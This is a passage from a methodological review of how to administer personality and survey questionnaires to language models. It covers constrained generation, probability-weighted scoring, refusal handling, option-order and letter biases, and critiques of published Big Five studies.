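Constrained generation prevents such replies. At each step, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the others, so the model can produce only a valid answer. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods of obtaining answers, using 32 million simulated responses to political surveys. They recommend trying constrained methods first. They presented the options as phrases and with identifiers, each in the original and reverse order. For models of 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement across these four versions was 0.74 with a constrained choice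 and 0.27 with first-token probabilities, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Their evidence on accuracy is less relevant to personality tests. Constrained choice predicted real people's answers much better than first-token probabilities did in three surveys about voting. In the only survey with a five-point scale, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

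Constrained generation also hides refusals. Suppose a model would begin a refusal with probability 0.95 and answer "4" or "3" with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02. Under constrained generation, it returns "4" in 60% of runs and "3" in 40%, and the data contain no sign that it would almost always have declined.

### The probability-weighted mean

If the service reveals token probabilities, the tester can calculate the average answer instead of estimating it from repeated runs. Services usually report the natural logarithm of each probability. With ℓₖ for the log-probability of answer k, the formula is:

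expected score = Σ k · exp(ℓₖ) ÷ Σ exp(ℓₖ), with both sums running from k = 1 to 5

Suppose the model gives "5" a probability of 0.48, "4" 0.24 and "3" 0.08, and the remaining 0.20 goes to words that begin other replies. The numerator is 5 × 0.48 + 4 × 0.24 + 3 × 0.08 = 3.60, the denominator is 0.80, and the expected score is 4.5. Dividing by 0.80 removes the other replies from the calculation, so the tester should record their total probability of 0.20 separately.

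The mean of repeated samples approaches the same 4.5, with some noise. Single answers from this distribution have a standard deviation of 0.67, so the standard error is 0.12 for the mean of 30 runs and 0.04 for a trait score averaged over eight such items. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) uses the formula where possible and takes 10 samples from models whose probabilities are unavailable. In this example, 10 samples give a standard error of 0.21 per item.

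The two methods correlated at .999 in seven of Contreras's models, which suggests that 30 runs were enough. However, a correlation doesn't detect a constant difference between the methods. And because both methods used the same prompt with the same option order, their agreement doesn't show whether position affected the answers.

Some answers take more than one token. Schwager and colleagues tried symbols such as "x1" and multiplied the probabilities of the successive tokens. Multiplication is also necessary for a scale from 0 to 10 if the model writes "10" as two tokens, since a "1" might then be a complete answer or the beginning of a 10. When the options are bare phrases, multiplication tends to give lower probabilities to longer ones, such as "Neither agree nor disagree".

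### When the first token is not the answer

Older studies often read the probabilities of the answer options at the first token of the reply. This works if the reply starts with the answer. If it starts with "I" or "Sure", the method still records the most probable option, even if all the options have tiny probabilities.

Wang and colleagues measured how often a model's first-token answer differed from its written answer. The mismatch was 66.2% for Llama2-7b-Chat and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explained much of the mismatch, but not all of it. Stricter format instructions reduced it in five of the six models but did not remove it. When the researchers shuffled the options, written answers were also more consistent than first-token answers, again in five of the six models. Some of the position bias reported in older work may therefore come from how researchers read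 the answers.

Later work mostly supports reading the written answer rather than token probabilities. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers generally scored higher than first-token answers on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Ahnert and colleagues advise against using token probabilities to simulate survey respondents. Contreras's .999 is consistent with both, because almost every reply contained the requested integer, and the two methods can differ only slightly when the probabilities belong to the token the model writes as its answer.

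A tester who wants to use probabilities should first compare them with written answers on a sample of items. Ishikura and colleagues used probabilities only when a reply didn't begin with a scale point or its label. This is risky because the first token is least informative for those replies.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so the program has to look for the answer after the reasoning. Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning. By then, the chain of thought may have almost fully determined the answer. If half of a model's chains of thought lead to a 4 and half to a 2, each run will give one of these numbers a probability near 1, and it will take repeated runs to find the average of 3.

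Reasoning also uses up output tokens. Contreras planned a limit of 256 tokens but raised it to 512 for most models and 4,096 for four reasoning models, because a model that reaches the limit while still reasoning never answers. A low limit first excludes the answers that take the most reasoning, and these are unlikely to be a random sample of all answers.

Reasoning slows models down and seems to add little accuracy in simulated surveys. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which tested how well models predict individual people's answers, it changed accuracy by at most two percentage points and made three models 3 to 21 times slower. Tosato and colleagues found that reasoning also tended to make personality ratings more variable. The tester should use the mode, with or without reasoning, that the scores are meant to describe and treat the other as a separate condition.

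### Refusals and invalid answers

Refusal rates vary widely between studies. Llama2-7b-Chat refused 51.4% of Wang and colleagues' opinion questions. Contreras cites a 2025 study that found rates near 30% for standard human questionnaires, but none of the 25 models Contreras tested exceeded 0.1%. These studies used different models, items and prompts, and they handled retries differently.

Scoring a refusal as a neutral 3 pulls the trait score towards the midpoint and makes a model that refuses look moderate. Leaving the refusal out is better, but the trait score then covers only the items the model answered. Unclear replies are also better left unscored. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, found that base models often listed several different options, and they counted such replies as invalid because turning them into a rating would have required too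 much interpretation.

Retrying, like constrained generation or the division by 0.80 above, gives the average answer on the condition that the model answers at all. This is reasonable to measure if the tester also reports how often the first attempt failed, and on which items. The retry should use the same prompt. When *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) retried prompts that asked for ratings of how desirable various statements were, it added a reminder that some items might mention sensitive topics. This produced complete data, but the difficult prompts had different instructions from the rest.

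### Scoring a shuffled trial

Changing the option order creates an opportunity for a serious scoring error. Suppose the item is "Worries a lot", which is forward-keyed for Neuroticism. The usual list runs from "A. Disagree strongly" to "E. Agree strongly", but on this trial the program has reversed the labels:

| Option on this trial | Correct score, from the label | Wrong score, from the position |
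|---|---|---|
| A. Agree strongly | 5 | 1 |
| B. Agree a little | 4 | 2 |
| C. Neither agree nor disagree | 3 | 3 |
| D. Disagree a little | 2 | 4 |
| E. Disagree strongly | 1 | 5 |

If the model answers "B" on a trial where B meant "Agree a little", the correct score is 4. A program that always applies the usual option order would score B as "Disagree a little" and record a 2. For a reverse-keyed item, the program should first convert the label to a 4, then subtract that from 6.

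Scoring a reversed list with the original order's letter values wrongly turns every score x into 6 − x. A model that always agrees slightly will then seem to score 4 in one order and 2 in the other, which looks like a large order effect, and will average exactly 3. A model that always answers "A" regardless of the item should score 1 in one order and 5 in the other, but this error gives it a 1 both times, which hides its position or identifier bias.

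This mistake is easier to make with numbered options, because the numbers already look like scores. Weeber and colleagues kept the numbers in place and reversed the labels, so a raw 5 on a reversed trial meant the bottom of the scale. If each number instead moves with its label, so that the list runs from "5 = Agree strongly" down to "1 = Disagree strongly", the raw number is already correct and reversing it would make it wrong.

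For every trial, the program should store the raw reply, the label attached to each identifier and the resulting score. It should build the prompt and the scoring key from the same shuffled list so that they always match. A quick test is to give the program invented replies that always choose "Agree strongly", whichever identifier that label has. Every score should be 5 before reverse-keying.

Reverse-keying needs its own check. An earlier version of Contreras's analysis failed to reverse-score some items when it calculated the scores for comparison with behaviour. On the Guardedness scale, the faulty scores correlated at −.42 with the correct ones. The reliability coefficients did not reveal the error, because the code that calculated them had reversed the items correctly.

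## Why models favour certain positions, letters and numbers

A model can answer the same item differently when the tester reverses the options, even if the scoring is correct. The reversal may change an option's position, its letter or number, and whether that letter or number keeps its usual meaning. To learn which of these changes affected the answers, the tester has to make them separately.

### Which change isolates which bias

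Suppose the usual list of options runs from "A. Disagree strongly" to "E. Agree strongly", or from 1 to 5 with the same labels, and that two models' answers don't depend on the item. One model always picks the last option, and the other always picks E (or 5).

| What the tester does | First line, last line | Answer of the model that picks the last place | Answer of the model that picks E (or 5) | What a changed answer points to |
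|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A. Disagree strongly, E. Agree strongly | Agree strongly | Agree strongly | – |
| Moves options under fixed letters | A. Agree strongly, E. Disagree strongly | Disagree strongly | Disagree strongly | place or identifier |
| Moves letters under fixed options | E. Disagree strongly, A. Agree strongly | Agree strongly | Disagree strongly | identifier |
| Moves whole lines | E. Agree strongly, A. Disagree strongly | Disagree strongly | Agree strongly | place |
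| Reverses labels under fixed numbers | 1. Agree strongly, 5. Disagree strongly | Disagree strongly | Disagree strongly | place, identifier or the number's usual meaning |

The most common method moves the options but keeps the letters in a fixed order, so it can't separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) put the correct answer to each question under A, B, C and D in turn. Some models avoided D, and the paper acknowledges that its test couldn't show whether the letter or the last position was responsible.

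If the labels are reversed but the numbers stay fixed, a model that tends to agree may still write 5 because 5 usually means strong agreement. On that trial 5 means the opposite, so the program records strong disagreement. The model has failed to follow the scale in the prompt, but its answer looks like a preference for the number 5 or for the last position.

The four lists with letters cover every combination of two label orders and two letter orders, so a tester who uses all four can estimate both biases. In two of the lists, the letters run backwards, which is unusual and may itself make the question harder.

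### The census experiment

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) is the best-known study of these biases in survey answers, but it is now mainly of historical interest because its models are old. The researchers gave 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's annual survey. They asked each question separately, labelled the choices A, B and so on, and recorded the probability each model gave to each letter as the next token.

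In the census data, answers to the question about sex split almost evenly, while most people answered "No" when asked whether they had given birth in the past year. A model that reflected the population would spread its probability evenly on the first question and concentrate it on the second. But each model spread its probability about as evenly on one question as on the other. Evenness varied much more between models than between questions, and the larger models spread their probability more evenly.

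The researchers suspected the format, so they repeated each question with the options in different orders and the letters always in alphabetical order. They used every possible order for questions with up to six options, up to 5,000 orders for longer ones, and up to 50 for OpenAI's models. From these runs, they calculated each model's A-bias on a question with k options:

A-bias = P(chosen identifier = "A") − 1/k

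The probability is averaged over the orders, and each option appears under A equally often, so a model that responds only to the content has an A-bias of 0, whatever its opinions. A model that always answers "A" has an A-bias of 0.5 on a two-option question and 0.8 on a five-option one. All the models had substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and about as strong in instruction-tuned models as in base models.

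Averaging over the orders also gives a corrected answer to each question. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, whichever option is labelled A. "Male" then gets 0.8 when it is listed first and 0.2 when it is listed second, so its average is 0.5. The base models behaved much like this, and their averaged answers were nearly uniform on every question and at every model size.

The apparent differences between those base models therefore came almost entirely from the format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which could seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too many men, depending on which option came first. On a five-point personality item, a model that chooses each option with equal probability has an expected score of 3, with or without reverse-keying, so it would look moderate on every trait.

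A uniform average across option orders doesn't show how strong the format bias was. A model that gives "male" a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.2 in the other has the same average as one that gives it 0.5 in both. Neither model favours an answer overall, but option order changes the first model's answers, so the tester needs to keep the results for each order.

Instruction-tuned models kept more of their differences between questions after averaging, so the questions' content affected their answers. Their answers still didn't resemble the population's. Even GPT-4's, which came closest, were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

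When the researchers repeated the work without OpenAI's models on about 3,800 questions from opinion and values surveys, the results were very similar. This suggests that the models did not give uniform answers to census questions only because they have no sex or health insurance.

### Letter or place?

In the main experiment, A always came first, so A-bias could be a preference for the letter or for the first position. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues separated the two in a further experiment with five families of open models. They randomised the order of the options and the letters independently, and collected 3,000 responses to each question from each model. Models showed both biases on most questions, but letter bias was more common, and position bias declined more as models got larger.

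Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, after testing 20 models on exam questions. Llama-30B scored 53.1% on MMLU with the options in their original order, 68.2% when every correct answer was under A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was under D.

To find the cause, they calculated the percentage of questions a model got right when the correct answer was A, when it was B, and so on, then took the standard deviation of these percentages. A model with no preference for any letter would have a value near 0. The table gives the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

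| Identifiers | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| A/B/C/D | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| The same letters, shuffled | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| a/b/c/d | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| (A)/(B)/(C)/(D) | 8.1 | 4.0 |
| 1/2/3/4 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| None | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Shuffling the letters breaks the link between letter and position. If position had been the main cause, the imbalance between letters should have mostly disappeared, but it hardly changed. Removing the letters nearly eliminated it. Using numbers instead of letters reduced the bias somewhat on both tests, but not enough for Zheng and colleagues to recommend them as a remedy.

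The result for options without identifiers is weaker evidence than it looks, because removing the identifiers also changes how the model answers, which may account for part of the improvement. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to write out the text of an option instead of a letter, and for the open models the researchers compared the probabilities of the complete option texts. Some models, including Llama-30B and Falcon-40B, still had a pronounced bias without letters. In two Llama 2 models the bias rose slightly on both tests, perhaps because letter and position preferences had been cancelling each other out.

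Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, attribute models' preference for certain options to position. They tested GPT-4, InstructGPT and Llama-2-13b on five sets of questions and found accuracy gaps of 13 to 85 percentage points between the best and worst orders. These gaps are much larger than the effect of an ordinary reshuffle, because the researchers used the answer key to find the most and least helpful order for each question separately. The 85-point gap means that reordering the options could switch Llama-2-13b between a right and a wrong answer on most of the algebra questions.

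Zheng and colleagues object that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka never varied the option letters. They are right, since moving options under fixed letters can't distinguish a bias towards certain letters from a bias towards certain positions. The experiments that separate the two suggest that letter bias is the larger, at least in models from 2023 and earlier. They also show position bias, which varies a good deal between models and tasks.

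### Proposed explanations

A simple explanation for A-bias is that "A" is a common first word in English sentences, so a model gives it a high probability at the start of any reply. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by replacing the letter B with I, which begins sentences even more often. The small models then preferred I to A.

If word frequency causes letter bias, less familiar letters should reduce it. The researchers tried a set beginning R, S and N, and found letter bias on somewhat fewer questions, but position bias increased substantially. The model seems to rely more on position when no letter stands out. A tester who replaces A to E with neutral symbols may therefore reduce letter bias but increase position bias, and still has to vary the order of the options.

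Frequency in English doesn't explain all the preferences. On a balanced sample of MMLU questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo chose C 32.3% of the time and A 22.5%. Perhaps C is often the correct answer in the exams that models read during training. But Zheng and colleagues suspect a combination of the data, its order, the size of the model and the training settings, because they found no consistent pattern among models of different sizes trained on the same data.

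A model could favour the last option because it is the most recent text before the answer. People choose early options more often when they read a list and late options more often when they hear it, according to a survey-research study cited in *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026). There is no obvious reason for a model to follow either pattern.

Telling the model about the problem doesn't solve it. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5-Turbo that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them fairly, its imbalance on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1. Asking it to reason first lowered the figure only to 4.5. *Set-LLM* describes a way to alter a trained model's architecture so that the order of the options can't affect its output. A tester can't do this to a commercial model, and the altered model would no longer be the one people use.

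### Why uncertain answers are the most vulnerable

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka propose that order matters when a model is unsure which of its top two or three options is right, and position bias then determines which one it picks. Several of their observations fit this explanation. Order made more difference on the sets of questions where models made more errors, and InstructGPT was also sensitive to order on more than 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was. When asked whether an order-sensitive question could have more than one highly probable answer, the models answered yes over 94% of the time, although this is hard to interpret without the rate for questions that order didn't affect.

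A formula that Zheng and colleagues use to correct for the bias shows how this could work. They assume that the probability of a letter is proportional to a product:

P(letter) ∝ prior preference for the letter × preference for the option under it

A letter bias can change a model's answer when its preference between the options is weak, but the same bias may have no effect on the answer when the preference is strong. Suppose a model has a prior preference of 0.6 for the letter A and 0.4 for B. If it prefers one option over the other by 0.55 to 0.45, the favoured option gets a probability of 0.65 under A but only 0.45 under B, so the answer changes with the order. If it prefers that option by 0.95 to 0.05, the probabilities are 0.97 under A and 0.93 under B, so the answer stays the same.

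The correction mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence. This doesn't confirm the formula, because dividing by a modest prior can only overturn a narrow preference. Better evidence comes from asking the same question with the options in both orders and seeing which answers change.

### Shuffling the LSAT

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from past papers of the American law school admission test, first with the five answers in their original order and then with them shuffled. No model's accuracy changed significantly, and none chose some letters significantly more often than others. GPT-5's accuracy went from 98.8% to 98.7%, Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 98.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 98.6% to 98.5%.

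Accuracy alone can hide a position bias. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the list, a preference for the last option helps on some questions and hurts on others, so total accuracy may stay the same. The share of questions on which a model went from right to wrong or from wrong to right is more informative. It ranged from 0.5% to 6.2% for the six large models, and was 30% and 25% for two small models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

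Much of this was probably random variation. When Ku asked the questions five times in the same order, the small models gave the same answer every time on only 35% and 45% of them, compared with 89% to 95% for the large models. The small models also gained about as many correct answers as they lost. That rules out a large effect on accuracy, but counting right and wrong answers doesn't detect switches from one wrong letter to another.

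The result shows that option order seldom overrides an answer the large models can work out. It is much weaker evidence about items where they have no such answer. In the formula above, a model that has solved the problem puts nearly all its preference on one option, so even a considerable letter bias would have no visible effect. "Is talkative" has no solution, and a model may find "Agree a little" and "Neither agree nor disagree" about equally suitable. A model could therefore get near-perfect LSAT scores and still have a letter or position bias that appears only on items like this.

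### Questions without an answer key

*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) provides a more relevant test because its questions call for judgement. It evaluates JEV, a commercial model released in September 2026 that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. In one task, JEV read two people's explanations of how interest rates move and decided which was more knowledgeable, with a tie as a third option. It judged each pair in both orders.

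Swapping the statements changed the winner in 8.8% of the pairs. In a second task, which asked which of two statements about the US debt ceiling expressed more uncertainty, the figure was 8.5%. Random variation can't explain most of these changes, because repeating 493 requests exactly produced the same winner 98.6% of the time. The changes in the first task depended heavily on how confident JEV was:

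| Probability of JEV's choice | Pairs | Winner changed |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.50 | 5,537 | 36.55% |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 2,984 | 11.46% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 2,881 | 1.39% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% |
| above 0.95 | 12,103 | 0.00% |

The pairs below 0.50 make up a fifth of the total but account for about 84% of the changes, as the uncertainty explanation predicts. This suggests that an overall rate can be misleading. Option order might not matter at all on a questionnaire where a model was confident about every item, but it could change a third of the answers on one full of items the model was unsure about.

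These figures are hard to apply to a chatbot's personality test for two reasons. JEV is a different kind of model, and its probabilities may be better than a chatbot's at showing when an answer is uncertain. In another task in the same study, comparing political parties, 74% of the probabilities from GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, were below 0.01 or above 0.99, so they would rarely mark an answer as uncertain. The options were also called "first" and "second", so moving a statement changed both its position and its name, and their effects can't be separated.

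The direction of the bias was also unpredictable. JEV leaned towards the second statement in the interest-rate task and had almost no overall lean in the debt-ceiling task, even though its maker says it tends to favour the first option. According to Columbia Business School, ChatGPT overwhelmingly favoured the first option when asked to evaluate alternatives such as job candidates. A tester therefore can't use a model's known bias on one kind of question to correct its answers to another.

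*GYROval*, a test of cultural values, shows what can happen if nobody varies the option order. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 scenarios, each with two defensible options. A model's score on a value dimension, such as secular versus sacred, is the proportion of its choices at one pole. A word-based check could identify that pole in 141 scenarios, and it was Option 2 in 129 of them. Every model saw the options in the same order.

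Suppose a model has no values and picks Option 2 in 70% of the scenarios. If the unidentified scenarios follow the same pattern, it will score 0.915 × 0.70 + 0.085 × 0.30 = 0.67. The real models scored between 0.55 and 0.84, so this score would not stand out, and it would look like a moderate preference for secular and emancipative choices.

The published scores may still be right. The researchers ran a pilot with the options in both orders and found no substantial effect, but they didn't record which models or how many scenarios they used, or how large an effect they could have detected. The 30 or more runs per scenario can't show whether order matters, because they all used the same order. Models keep roughly the same ranking across topics, roles and languages, but this doesn't rule out an order effect, because a constant preference for Option 2 would make the rankings more stable.

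Didenko and colleagues suggest checks for position bias that need no answer key, and plan to rerun part of the test with the options in both orders. A model that sees every scenario in both orders and has no position preference will choose each position exactly half the time, whatever its values. The tester can also count how often the choice changes when the options swap positions. As with item order, repeated runs in the same order show how much of that count is random variation.

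## How much option order changes personality scores

Personality items have no correct answer, so option order can affect responses more than it can on an exam. Published estimates of the effect on Big Five scores range from a few hundredths of a point to more than two points on a five-point scale. The choice of model explains part of this range, and much of the rest comes from how researchers calculated scores and what they compared.

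### The symmetry test

*Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* proposed that a respondent should give the same answer to an item whatever order the options come in, a requirement called option-order symmetry. The paper treats this as necessary for trusting a personality score.

The requirement that option order not affect scores comes from research on people. The preprint of *Investigating the Applicability of Self-Assessment Tests for Personality Measurement of Large Language Models* (Gupta and colleagues, 2023) cites two studies, by Rammstedt and Krebs (2007) and by Robie and colleagues (2022), as finding that reversing the options leaves human personality scores unchanged.

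Exact symmetry is a stricter standard than people meet, though. Someone who retakes the BFI-44 after three months won't repeat every answer, and researchers don't treat this as a failure of the questionnaire. A model at temperature zero that gives 3 and 4 almost equal probability may switch between them after any small change to the prompt. How much the scores change when the options are reordered therefore matters more than whether they change at all.

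The symmetry experiment used five base models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters and about 1,000 items from the International Personality Item Pool. The options ran from "(A). Very Accurate" to "(E). Very Inaccurate", and then the other way round under the same letters. None of the five models passed. GPT-NeoX-20B is the clearest case:

| Trait | Original order | Reversed order | Always "Very Accurate" | Always "Very Inaccurate" |
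|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.38 | 2.62 | 3.38 | 2.62 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.06 | 2.90 | 3.10 | 2.90 |
| Extraversion | 3.23 | 2.72 | 3.28 | 2.72 |
| Agreeableness | 2.89 | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.08 |
| Neuroticism | 3.60 | 2.38 | 3.62 | 2.38 |

In the original order, the model chose (A) for 99% of the items. With the order reversed, its scores were exactly those of a respondent who answers "Very Inaccurate", now option (A), to every item. Nearly every answer moved four points, from one end of the scale to the other, yet Conscientiousness changed by only 0.16, while Neuroticism fell by 1.22.

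The keys explain the difference. If a new option order moves every answer on a trait by the same amount d, then

change in trait score = d × (forward-keyed items − reverse-keyed items) ÷ number of items

On a balanced scale this is zero, so a nearly unchanged trait score is poor evidence that the answers barely changed. A tester also needs to check the answers to individual items.

The researchers also gave the models the template with the statement left blank. Each model favoured the same option as when there was a statement to judge, so the template had largely determined the answers. The researchers tried to correct for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability in the blank template. In the version without letters, where the models had kept choosing a single option in either order, the correction made the answers more varied but also made them depend on order. The largest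 difference between orders was in GPT-Neo-2.7B's Neuroticism score, which was 2.23 in one order and 2.77 in the other.

### Three templates, each reversed

These were all base models. Gupta and colleagues moved on to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo) and three Llama 2 chat models. They gave each model 300 items, 60 per trait, at a temperature of 0.01, using the three templates borrowed from earlier studies:

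- Template 1 has letters, from "(A). Very Accurate" to "(E). Very Inaccurate".
- Template 2 has numbers, from "1 = Very much like me" to "5 = Not like me at all".
- Template 3 has no list of options and only explains that 1 is agree and 5 is disagree.

They then reversed each template. In the first two, the descriptions switched order while the letters or numbers stayed in place, and in the third, the two ends of the scale swapped meanings.

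Reversing the option order changed ChatGPT's mean Openness score from 4.48 to 4.03 with template 1, from 3.32 to 3.68 with template 2, and from 2.57 to 3.60 with template 3. Because the score fell with one template and rose with the other two, no single correction for order would work across templates. The choice of template also mattered much less after the reversal, with the gap between the highest and lowest means shrinking from 1.91 points to 0.43.

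The next table shows how much each model's published means changed when a template was reversed. Each figure is the average absolute change across the five traits.

| Model | Template 1 | Template 2 | Template 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.14 | 0.95 | 1.20 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.69 | 0.15 | 1.72 |

The largest single change in the table was in Llama 2 7B, whose mean for Extraversion rose from 2.37 to 4.70 with template 3. The mean can also barely change when the answers change a lot. With template 1, Llama 2 13B's mean for Openness went from 4.00 to 3.98, but the standard deviation of its answers fell from 0.93 to 0.13 because it gave a mix of answers in one order and almost all 4s in the other.

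Template 3 produced the largest changes in all four models. It has no list, so a preference for a position in the list can't be the cause. Oddly, ChatGPT's reversed means with this template are almost the same as 6 minus its original means. The reversed means are 3.60, 3.53, 3.60, 3.22 and 3.55, and subtracting the original means from 6 gives 3.43, 3.47, 3.53, 3.32 and 3.48.

This may have happened because ChatGPT wrote much the same numbers both times and ignored the change in what they meant. Or ChatGPT may have followed the scale correctly both times, and the researchers didn't convert the two sets of numbers to a common direction before comparing them. In that case, most of the 0.95 in the table would come from a scoring error. The means are consistent with both explanations, so telling which is right would require the raw replies.

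### Were the reverse-keyed answers rescored?

A more serious scoring problem affects the whole study. In each version of the test, ChatGPT's five trait means are close together, and Neuroticism is as high as the rest. With template 1 reversed, the means are 4.03 for Openness, 4.05 for Conscientiousness, 4.02 for Extraversion, 3.93 for Agreeableness and 4.02 for Neuroticism. Taken at face value, these scores describe someone who is organised, sociable, kind and chronically anxious to about the same degree.

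ChatGPT's 60 Neuroticism answers have a mean of 4.02 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so 59 must have been scored 4 and one scored 5. If the researchers rescored the reverse-keyed items using the IPIP-NEO-300 keys, then with one exception ChatGPT must have agreed moderately with 33 statements such as "Worry about things" and disagreed moderately with 27 statements of the opposite kind.

It is much more likely that ChatGPT answered "Moderately Accurate" to nearly everything and that the researchers averaged the answers without rescoring them. Scored properly, the same answers would have a mean of (33 × 4 + 27 × 2) ÷ 60 = 3.10 and a standard deviation of about 1.00. The preprint never mentions rescoring.

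The Agreeableness scores are further evidence of this. With template 1 in its original order, Agreeableness had the lowest mean of the five traits for all four models, which is strange because chatbots tend to describe themselves favourably. But the items for this trait include "Use others for my own ends". A model that rejects such a statement gets a low number, which lowers its Agreeableness score unless the item is rescored.

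If this is right, the table above shows changes in how much the models agreed with statements in general, not changes in their trait scores. ChatGPT's Neuroticism mean rose by 1.03 with template 3. If all 60 answers had risen by that amount, a correctly scored mean would have changed by 1.03 × (33 − 27) ÷ 60, or 0.10, according to the formula given earlier. The true change could be larger if the reversal affected answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items differently, but the published means don't show whether it did.

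Many models of this period agreed with both a statement and its opposite. Shu and colleagues (2024), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, tested 17 models with variations that included switching the response options and negating the statements. They report that most of the models had low consistency when statements were negated.

### What the significance tests compared

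Gupta and colleagues support their conclusion with 30 significance tests per model, 15 for templates and 15 for option order. They used the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the answers from two conditions together and checks whether answers from one condition tend to rank higher. For ChatGPT, 29 of the 30 tests were significant. Of the 15 order tests, 8 were significant for Llama 2 70B, 11 for the 13B model and 13 for the 7B model.

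But the 15 order tests compare the three templates with each other using only the reversed scale, so they test the templates a second time and don't compare the two orders. For each trait, the tests compare templates 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3.

A model whose answers depend on the template but not on the option order would fail the order tests exactly as often as the template tests. Another model's answers could shift by a full point whenever the scale is reversed, regardless of template, and it would still pass all of these tests.

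The right comparison is between each template and its own reversal. The preprint includes those results among its p-values for every pair of the six prompts. For ChatGPT, the researchers report significant differences between almost all pairs, for all traits. The published means are consistent with this, since reversing the options changed ChatGPT's Openness score by about four to ten standard errors for each of the three templates. For Llama 2 70B with template 1, however, the change was 0.11, less than one standard error. So the counts of 8, 11 and 13 shouldn't be quoted as evidence about option order, although ChatGPT's answers clearly depended on it.

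A paired test would suit this design better, because the same 60 items appear in both orders. Comparing each item with itself removes differences between items and shows how many answers changed and in which direction.

Gupta and colleagues kept the conclusion in the version they published in 2024. The abstract describes the differences between templates as statistically significant for all traits in most cases, but its only statement about order is that the scores "are not robust to the order of the options".

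### A favourable verdict from 2,500 settings

Huang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the same study as their side experiment on item order, described above. In the published version, *On the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2024), they judge the BFI satisfactorily reliable for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the same model family that Gupta and colleagues used.

They combined five instructions, five wordings of the items, ten languages, five kinds of identifier and two option orders, which makes 2,500 settings. In the ascending order, the first identifier means strong disagreement, and in the descending order it means strong agreement. Each order therefore has 1,250 settings. Averaged over everything else, the two orders differed as follows:

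| Trait | Descending minus ascending | Standard deviation over all settings | Human standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.09 | 0.44 | 0.7 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.16 | 0.39 | 0.7 |
| Extraversion | −0.04 | 0.43 | 0.9 |
| Agreeableness | +0.13 | 0.38 | 0.7 |
| Neuroticism | −0.14 | 0.42 | 0.8 |

These differences are real but small. The one for Conscientiousness is about ten times its standard error, and even the smallest, for Extraversion, has a p-value of 0.01. When half the settings use each order, a difference of d between the orders adds d²/4 to the variance. For Conscientiousness this is 0.0064 out of 0.152, or about 4%, and the share is lower for the other traits. Rewording the items had a larger effect. One version lowered Extraversion by 0.29 compared with the others.

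When the scale listed agreement first, four of the five BFI traits moved in the flattering direction, including a fall in Neuroticism. By the formula above, a general increase in agreement would instead have raised all five scores, and Openness the most because it has the fewest reverse-keyed items.

Order mattered a great deal in some settings, though the averages don't show it. The researchers found 77 outliers, about 3% of the total, and report that nearly all combined Arabic numerals, descending order, and prompts in Arabic or Chinese. That description can't be exact, because only 50 settings have all three features. They suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo had trouble connecting the numbers with their descriptions in these languages. Writing 5 to agree on a reversed scale reverses the score, but a few such cases barely affect an average over 1,250 settings.

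A tester can catch this mistake by asking for the description along with the number. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, when they gave 193 questions from the World Values Survey to Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and required it to copy the chosen line exactly, number and words. If the model replies "5: Strongly agree" when 5 stands for strong disagreement, the program can flag the contradiction. The tester could not see this contradiction from the number alone. The example answer in their own prompt contains a similar mistake, since it reads "4: Agree strongly" although the list just above it gives that answer the number 1.

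### Why the two studies disagree

Huang and colleagues suggest that Gupta's group got unstable scores because it took the most common answer out of 5 or 10, whereas Huang's group averaged its answers. The two groups' methods don't fit this explanation. Gupta's group used a temperature of 0.01 and mentions repeated sampling only as an alternative that leads to the same answer. Huang's group used a temperature of zero, so both groups recorded the model's most probable answer.

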